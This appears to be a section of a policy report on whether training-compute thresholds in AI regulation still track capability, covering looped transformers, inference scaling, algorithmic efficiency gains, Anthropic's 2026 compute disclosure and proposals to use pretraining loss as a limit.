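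### Counting the passes

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, an early large language model of this type. Two opening layers turn each token into a list of numbers, and a block of four layers then revises that list repeatedly. On every pass the block also receives the output of the opening layers, which keeps the process stable. Two closing layers produce the prediction. Huginn has eight layers, but with 32 passes each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations.

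Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all in the looped block, on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If each token passes through the block four times, the true total is four times as large, about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That assumes the backward pass goes back through all four passes. Developers often stop it early to save memory and arithmetic. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, give a formula that covers this case:

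training compute ≈ 6 × tokens × (P₁ + P₂ × (F + 2B) / 3)

P₁ is the number of parameters used once per token, and P₂ is the number in the looped block. F is the number of forward passes, and B is the number of those passes that the backward pass retraces. Retracing a pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. If the developer in the example retraced only the last two passes, the total would be 2.4 × 10²⁵.

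The table applies this formula to Huginn and the two Ouro models described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The Ouro team began with eight passes and cut the number to four when training became unstable.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Passes in training | Usual formula (FLOP) | Count with passes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
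| Huginn | 3.5 | 0.8 | 32 on average, at most 8 retraced | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 | 7.7 | 8, then 4 | 6.5 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 | 7.7 | 8, then 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ |

Huginn and the smaller Ouro model exceed the European Commission's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, although the usual formula puts both below it. The formula's estimates are too low by a factor of four to seven, while the Commission's guidelines call for estimates within 30%. A developer might still think that the formula in the guidelines applies, since a looped transformer can be dense.

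A hardware count avoids the problem. Geiping and colleagues report that 4,096 chips, each sustaining 52 to 64 trillion operations per second, processed 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second. That is about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 1.7 × 10²³ for the whole run. That total is 40% above the count in the table, perhaps partly because the team discarded intermediate results to save memory and then recomputed them.

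Outsiders will find it harder to estimate the training compute of looped models. The published numbers of active parameters and tokens are usually enough for a dense or sparse model, but for a looped model they also need the number of forward and backward passes at each stage of training, which nobody can work out from the trained parameters.

### What an extra pass is worth

Even an accurate total is a good proxy only if repeating a layer adds about as much ability as adding a new one. Xiong and colleagues tested this in nearly 600 training runs, with models of 58 to 919 million parameters and up to 16 passes. They expressed the value of looping as the number of separate copies of the block that would lower the loss equally:

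value of T passes ≈ exp(1.11 × (1 − T^−1.26))

| Passes, all retraced | Value in separate copies of the block | Compute per effective parameter, relative to no looping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 4.34 |

The last column applies to the team's own models, in which the looped block holds about half of the parameters. By this formula, a block is never worth more than about three copies, however often it runs. In a direct comparison, a looped model with 344 million parameters that ran its block twice had a slightly lower loss than an ordinary model with 471 million. The looped model needed less memory because it had 27% fewer parameters, but it took 8% more compute to train.

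If a formula fitted to models a hundred times smaller still holds, four passes in the example with 100 billion parameters would be worth 2.5 copies, and the model would match an ordinary one with 250 billion parameters. Training that ordinary model on the same text would take about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the looped model's true count of 3.6 × 10²⁵ overstates its ability by about 60%. Overstating is the safer error for an initial filter, which would miss the model if it used the usual formula's count of 9 × 10²⁴.

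*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fits a different curve, in which the value grows as the number of passes to the power 0.46. On this curve, four passes are worth only 1.9 copies, but the value has no upper limit. Xiong and colleagues found that a curve with a limit better predicted the results of runs they had left out of the fit. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi found the same in a Meta study, *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026).

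The Meta team also found that the limit is higher in sparse models, where the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that looping saved 6.8 to 18.0% of the training compute in sparse models of up to 54 billion parameters. Its recipe runs the middle half of the layers twice, while keeping the operations per token, the total parameters and the memory for keys and values almost the same as in an ordinary sparse model. The saving may increase with scale, since the looped models' loss fell faster as compute grew, but so far it is smaller than the 30% error that the Commission allows.

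The Ouro results look much better than this, but they are weak evidence about the effect of looping itself. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model scored 82.4 on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 59.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and 67.4 against 73.2 on the MMLU knowledge test. By the counts above, its training took about 42% as much compute as Qwen3-4B's. However, the two models learned from different data, and Ouro's last stage of training used many worked questions and answers. Alibaba had also trained its model on 36 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for its size.

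Loss may still understate how much looping helps reasoning. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment that compared 12 layers applied twice with 24 separate layers. Both models performed 24 layer applications per token and were trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, but scored 34.3 against 29.3 on mathematical word problems. This advantage was inconsistent across looped models. Those with eight, six and four separate layers, repeated to the same depth, differed from the 24-layer model by −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 points on the same problems.

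Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that looping helps a model combine the information it stores but doesn't let it store more. When they trained small models to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per parameter. They also tested the models on nested arithmetic problems, which had to be answered without written working. On the hardest set, a model with three layers applied four times was right 92% of the time, compared with 35% for a model with twelve separate layers.

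In their largest test, Chen and colleagues compared a looped model with 0.3 billion active parameters to an ordinary one with 0.6 billion. Both were sparse models trained with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP each. With four or five passes, the looped model was about as good at reasoning as the ordinary one, but it scored 27 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while the ordinary model scored 40. A threshold based on training compute therefore treats models alike even when their strengths differ.

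### More passes when the model is used

Huginn was trained with a random number of passes so that users could choose the number later. It solved essentially none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test with one pass, and 35 to 42% with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Running 32 passes takes about as much arithmetic per token as running an ordinary transformer with 50 billion parameters, although Huginn has only 3.5 billion.

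The gains shrink quickly on easier tasks. On a set of simple science questions, Huginn scored 57% with four passes, 66% with eight and 70% with 32. Extra passes also slow the model down. Le and colleagues cite a test in which going from 16 passes to 32 cut its output from 380 to 201 tokens per second.

Extra passes can also lower a looped model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's final versions with four passes and tested them with up to eight. The larger model's reasoning version scored 76% on olympiad problems with four passes and 39% with eight. *Parcae* (2026), a study of looped models, found that the benefit of extra passes at run time levels off along a predictable curve. At the end of training, a developer can therefore measure how many passes a looped model can benefit from, and a regulator could ask for that number.

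Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 also do extra work at run time, but they do it by writing a chain of thought, a long text in which they work through a problem before answering. Each token of this text requires another run through the model, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many.

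*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped model can in principle reproduce a chain of thought internally, with each pass replacing a written step. Le and colleagues point out that the proof also gives the looped model extra token positions and a wider internal representation, so the passes alone do not account for the result. In practice a developer can combine looping with written reasoning, as the Ouro team did. Written reasoning matters more for compute thresholds because its length depends much less on what the model did in training.

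### How much training inference can replace

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute can be replaced by inference compute, which is used to run a finished model. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than normal typically gives the same performance as using about 100 times more training compute. The gains then level off for most tasks, but they continue in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute matches 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

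Some of the evidence comes from repeated sampling, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the system keeps the best answer. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times more training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. Repeated sampling works well for such tasks because a computer can often check the answers. Without a way to pick out the right answer, a thousand attempts may be little better than ten. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure the trade-off between training and inference compute, so the estimates are rough.

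Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a simpler rule of thumb, counting in factors of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷. The slope is within the range of Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates, but their estimates for most tasks level off at about 10²⁶. Ord acknowledges such plateaus, which more computation alone cannot overcome, but notes that companies were pushing them back quickly. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

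Cost also limits how much computation can move to run time, because a developer pays for training once but extra inference adds a cost to every answer. Ord calculates that if each task needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks. That makes heavy inference unattractive for an ordinary chat service. The cost matters much less to a user who cares about a handful of difficult problems, and a single success could be enough to cause serious harm.

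### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord concludes that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach of training-compute thresholds". If enough compute at run time lets a model below the threshold perform like one above it, the threshold no longer separates potentially dangerous models from the rest.

A regulator can correct for more efficient training by lowering the threshold, but that alone does not correct for computation moved to run time. The same model, with the same training total, is more or less capable depending on how much computation its user runs. A threshold low enough to account for the heaviest use would also cover many models that almost everyone uses lightly.

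The argument applies only to inference after training. Ord distinguishes this from inference that a developer uses to make better training data, for example by having a model attempt many proofs and keeping the correct ones. The European count already includes most of that inference when the developer keeps the data private.

Ord suggests that the rules might cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus any model above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, that its developer has trained to benefit from heavy inference. This keeps the test tied to the model, since a developer knows whether it has trained a model this way. The lower threshold would cover DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose base model, V3, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

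Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut. A bigger difficulty is that training models to reason has since become routine, so the lower threshold would apply to most new language models and the higher one would hardly matter. The lower threshold would cover even the small Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length. Pistillo and Villalobos count fewer than 40 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 that had trained one above 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁴ might have been workable for a light reporting duty then, but the number of developers above it grows as training gets cheaper.

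### Proposals to count inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference compute into its equivalent in training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ operations per request. If its developer uses 10¹⁵ instead, they treat the excess as equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute. The model then counts as 10²⁶ FLOP and falls under the European rules.

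The baseline in this example is far too low. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the efficient ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has about 91 billion parameters, so it uses about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. The "normal" request is therefore less than one token long, and 10¹⁵ operations produce about 5,500 tokens, an ordinary number for a reasoning model. Applied literally, the rule would multiply the compute counted for almost every model that writes long answers. A workable version would use the length of a typical answer as the baseline, which officials would have to define for each kind of task.

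Even with a better baseline, someone has to know how much inference a model will use. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but it cannot know how many attempts a customer will make at a problem or what software another company will build around the model. If the developer publishes the parameters, it may never find out. Ord describes the change as a move from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of them, and considers the second much harder.

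The legal wording would also have to change. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative compute used for training would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable. The Act's rules also refer to models, but the danger may come from a larger system in which a model runs many times. Caputo recommends that regulators monitor inference compute alongside other inputs, such as data and new algorithms, and require more openness from developers.

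*Beyond Training* explains why inference is harder to monitor than training, even through cloud companies. In a large training run, one identifiable customer uses many chips for weeks. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, and inspecting them affects users' privacy. The paper reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. It rates none as adequate when a capable state runs the model itself and wants to deceive the inspectors. Methods that depend on a cloud provider are also much less effective when people run open models on their own hardware.

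Besides its threshold for models, Executive Order 14110 had one for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, regardless of what the computers were doing, as Caputo notes. That is the rated 16-bit speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. At full speed, such a centre could produce 100,000 answers per second at 10¹⁵ operations each. A capacity threshold can identify companies able to run AI on an enormous scale, but a user who uses a lot of computation on a few hard problems needs only a tiny fraction of such a centre.

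## Efficiency gains and the frontier models of 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. That puts most of its 2026 models below the thresholds in California, New York and South Korea.

Two of the company's co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, made the disclosure. They were also listed first and second on the 2020 scaling laws paper that underlies the case for compute thresholds. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that many of the models had used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, which he said has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

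Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Compute would remain "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### Which models are below the line

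McCandlish confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, so Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by counting only pretraining. It is less clear whether the totals include the computation used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission would add if the data are private.

Anthropic did not name the models. "Most" is a count of releases, so the small Haiku 5.5 counts as much as Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company has released. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models, replied in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov suggested that the models below the threshold may be Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If that is right, the American threshold still covers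 the strongest Claude models but misses several that were near the frontier when they came out.

Anthropic did not say how far off the public estimates were either, but Nesov's own revision gives an idea. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

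6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The new total is about a quarter of the old one. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the compute estimate grows with the square of the model's size, so a modest error in size produces a large error in compute. Outsiders have to infer the size from indirect evidence, such as the profit a company would make by serving a model of a given size at its published price.

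Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models' training compute is still well above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the disclosure weakens the higher threshold much more than the lower one.

### How fast the required compute falls

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers collect models from several years and record each one's training compute and results. They then fit a curve that predicts results from compute and date. From this they can work out how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same result.

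In 2024 Anson Ho and others analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, using how well each model predicted standard texts as the measure of performance. They found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their margin of error ran from five to 14 months, or from a 5.3-fold to a 1.8-fold reduction each year.

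*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores instead. Leading models usually get close to full marks on a new benchmark within months or a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The paper's statistical model puts the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, so it can compare models that never took the same test. The paper estimates that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

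Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a published range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how quickly each rate would erode a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
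| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

President Biden's executive order introduced the figure of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, a little over three years before the disclosure. At either of the two lower rates, a developer could now use less compute than the European threshold to match what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could have done then.

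The threefold and sixfold estimates differ partly because the first is based on how well models predict text and the second on test scores. Text prediction mostly reflects pretraining, whereas test scores also reflect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If developers have also become better at those later stages, an estimate based on test scores should be higher.

Both methods depend on knowing how much compute each model used. If researchers overestimate the newest models' compute by a factor of four, they underestimate the total efficiency gain by the same factor. Over three years, a true gain of 9.5-fold a year would then look like sixfold a year. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a reason to think that efficiency estimates based on public compute figures for recent closed models are too low.

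Barnett writes that as training becomes more efficient, governments enforcing an international ban on training above a set amount of compute would have to keep lowering the limit for monitored data centres, and developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. At 40% utilization, completing a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100 chips. A run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 1,100 chips over the same period, and one of 4.6 × 10²³ takes about 135.

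backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for such agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and nobody has established that.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ by the standards of December 2025. As methods improved, a threshold set in effective compute would automatically apply to models trained with fewer operations.

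Anthropic used the measure in its 2024 safety policy, under which a fourfold increase triggered new tests. The company judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that threshold, although it was more capable than the earlier Claude 3 Opus.

The main difficulty for a law is choosing the multiplier. After three years, the efficiency gain is 27-fold at the lower of Ho's two rates and 216-fold at the higher, so estimates of the same model's effective compute could differ by a factor of eight. That is nearly as large as the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

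The multiplier can also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this hardly distorts AI companies' own figures, because they probably remeasure their progress every few months at their current scale. A regulator would need access to those experiments to do the same.

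For a compute threshold, gains in hardware utilization belong outside the multiplier, because they make operations cheaper without making each one more useful. As chips get faster and training runs spread over more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep utilization from falling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this work does not show up as algorithmic progress from the outside.

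The concept of effective compute also helps to settle whether compute or algorithms contribute more to progress. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold efficiency gain a year then accounts for 44% of the growth in effective compute, and a sixfold gain for 56%. Ho's 2024 study found that added compute had contributed more than better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, guesses that algorithms now account for 60 to 80% of progress, which is closer to Kaplan's view.

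### Architecture, data, training methods and distillation

If developers had adopted both sparse and hybrid designs within the past three years, and the gains of about sevenfold and twofold had multiplied fully, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 14. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it rose 216-fold over the three years, so other changes must have contributed a factor of at least 15. If it improved threefold a year, it rose 27-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 2 for other changes.

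Architecture could thus account for up to half of recent progress on one estimate and most of it on the other. Its real share is probably smaller in both cases, because some developers adopted sparse designs before this period and separate gains often overlap. Architecture mattered more over a longer period. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, most of the gain up to 2023 came from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

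The evidence about training methods is clearer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but 机器之心 reports that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's internal index of ability, which combines many benchmarks. Since the three were equally good at predicting text, most of the improvement must have come from what Anthropic did after pretraining.

Progress across the industry fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a similar public index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

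Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to an estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI doing part of the research.

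In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Each company's progress doubled in speed only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If reinforcement learning had caused the first doubling and AI assistance a second, the frontier as a whole should now be moving at four times its old pace, and it isn't. Neither explanation involves a new architecture.

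Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds the compute that researchers use for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, METR's figures attribute 80% of the speed-up to AI, and allowing for the growth of research compute reduces that to less than half. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research compute also grew fourfold in a year, it would by itself make software progress 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9 times as fast.

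Compute thresholds do not cover this spending. Renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but a company with a large research budget can find ways to use less compute in its final training runs.

The share of efficiency gains that comes from better data is the hardest to isolate, because developers rarely publish their data and tend to change it along with everything else, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

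A distilled model can have a low compute total even though it depends on a teacher model that took much more compute to train. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's total would be low because some rules, such as the European ones, do not count the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher would still fall under the rules if its own training compute exceeded the threshold.

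There is little evidence on how common this is at Anthropic. A commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) noticed that Kaplan's post compares the alignment of Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in one chart, and took this as a sign that all four went through similar reinforcement learning. If so, the smaller models are less likely to have been distilled from larger models that had already gone through it, though they could still have been distilled during pretraining.

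On this evidence, better training methods have weakened compute thresholds at least as much as changes in architecture have in recent years, so architecture isn't the main danger at present. Training methods are also harder for a regulator to see. Anyone can read an open model's architecture from its published files, but the company keeps its training methods private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If one company's secret methods let it use a quarter of the operations its rivals need, the same compute total will correspond to different abilities at different companies, even if they all use the same architecture.

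### Hooker's criticism and the 2026 models

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds as governments have set them are likely to fail. Better data, instruction tuning and tools improve a model's abilities with very little training compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not which abilities it will have, and nobody has shown that risk changes at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If governments want to keep using compute, Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold as the field changes and combining it with other measures.

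Hooker's evidence includes many small models that outperform larger ones, as Meta's Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B. Llama also took less compute to train, which its size alone doesn't establish because developers often train small models on more text. Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 7.2 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much, and Meta released it only seven months later. Both models are dense transformers, so the gain must have come mainly from data and training.

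Defenders of thresholds can reply that efficiency gains don't remove the advantage of having more compute. A method that lets a small developer match last year's best model also lets the developer with the most chips build a better one. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) supports both sides. On two benchmarks, models trained with more compute scored higher, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The analysis left out many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies knew their training compute.

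Anthropic's 2026 models are a good test, because one company built them all within a few months and scored them on one index. According to 机器之心, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August. Opus 5.5, from a line of smaller models, overtook both in September with 177.4. Fable 5.2 then regained the lead with 179.4. The larger models lead when both lines are up to date, as the defenders would expect, but their lead lasted only about as long as it took Anthropic to improve its methods.

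The reply therefore justifies paying special attention to the largest runs of the day, rather than to all runs above a fixed number of operations. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model in June, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that the methods available since then are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match it with about 10²⁶, and another small improvement would bring an equally capable model below the American threshold.

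Some new models will probably still exceed the threshold. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 15 times the American figure. Kaplan suggests that it may become possible to stay at the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a company with enough chips will usually gain by using more. If Nesov is right, the American laws would apply to Anthropic's largest model but not to smaller models that are as capable as its largest was a few months earlier.

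## Measuring the model: loss, capability indices and evaluations

A law that counts training operations misses any model that reaches the same ability with fewer of them. The law could instead measure the model itself, by how well it predicts text, how it scores across many benchmarks, or whether it can do specific dangerous things.

### Pretraining loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", then gives "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.1. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

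loss = (3.00 + 0.92 + 2.30) / 3 = 2.07

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.9, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that gave equal probability to eight tokens at each step, one of them correct, would have about the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

A threshold set in loss would not depend on how much compute training used. If a sparse or hybrid model reached the threshold loss with a seventh of the compute a dense transformer needs, the rule would still cover both. Developers can also forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, so a duty could still apply before training ends.

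### OpenAI's curve and the proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

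This relies on a metric much more heavily than existing compute thresholds do, since those mostly trigger tests and reports. An error in the metric would block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the earlier rate and 16 months at the later one.

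The cause of the change is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text, and its newer models have probably trained on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described its model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. On this reading, the steep part of the curve reflects a backlog of progress, and the rate should slow again. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. The published data can't show whether it is right, because the steep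 part covers less than a year.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining is only the first part of making a modern model, and loss does not measure the rest. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

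Kaplan's evidence includes the three Claude Sonnet models whose scores on Anthropic's capability index rose while their loss stayed almost the same. This contrast is even greater among OpenAI's models. The table also gives the same models' scores on Epoch AI's public index, with uncertainty ranges.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
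| o1 (December 2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress at OpenAI's earlier rate, while the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Any minimum loss limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 is weaker, and a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 alone.

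Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and differ little in loss, but Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 152 on its capability index.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured how fast a loss limit would go out of date. Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models of the day. A strict cap on loss would therefore have allowed about half of the progress, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75%.

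At that rate, ability at a fixed loss would rise about 20 points in three years, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. Under a real cap, developers would move staff and chips to the later stages of training, so ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than 6.9 points a year. A loss threshold should still stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because better architectures and other improvements in pretraining also weaken a compute threshold.

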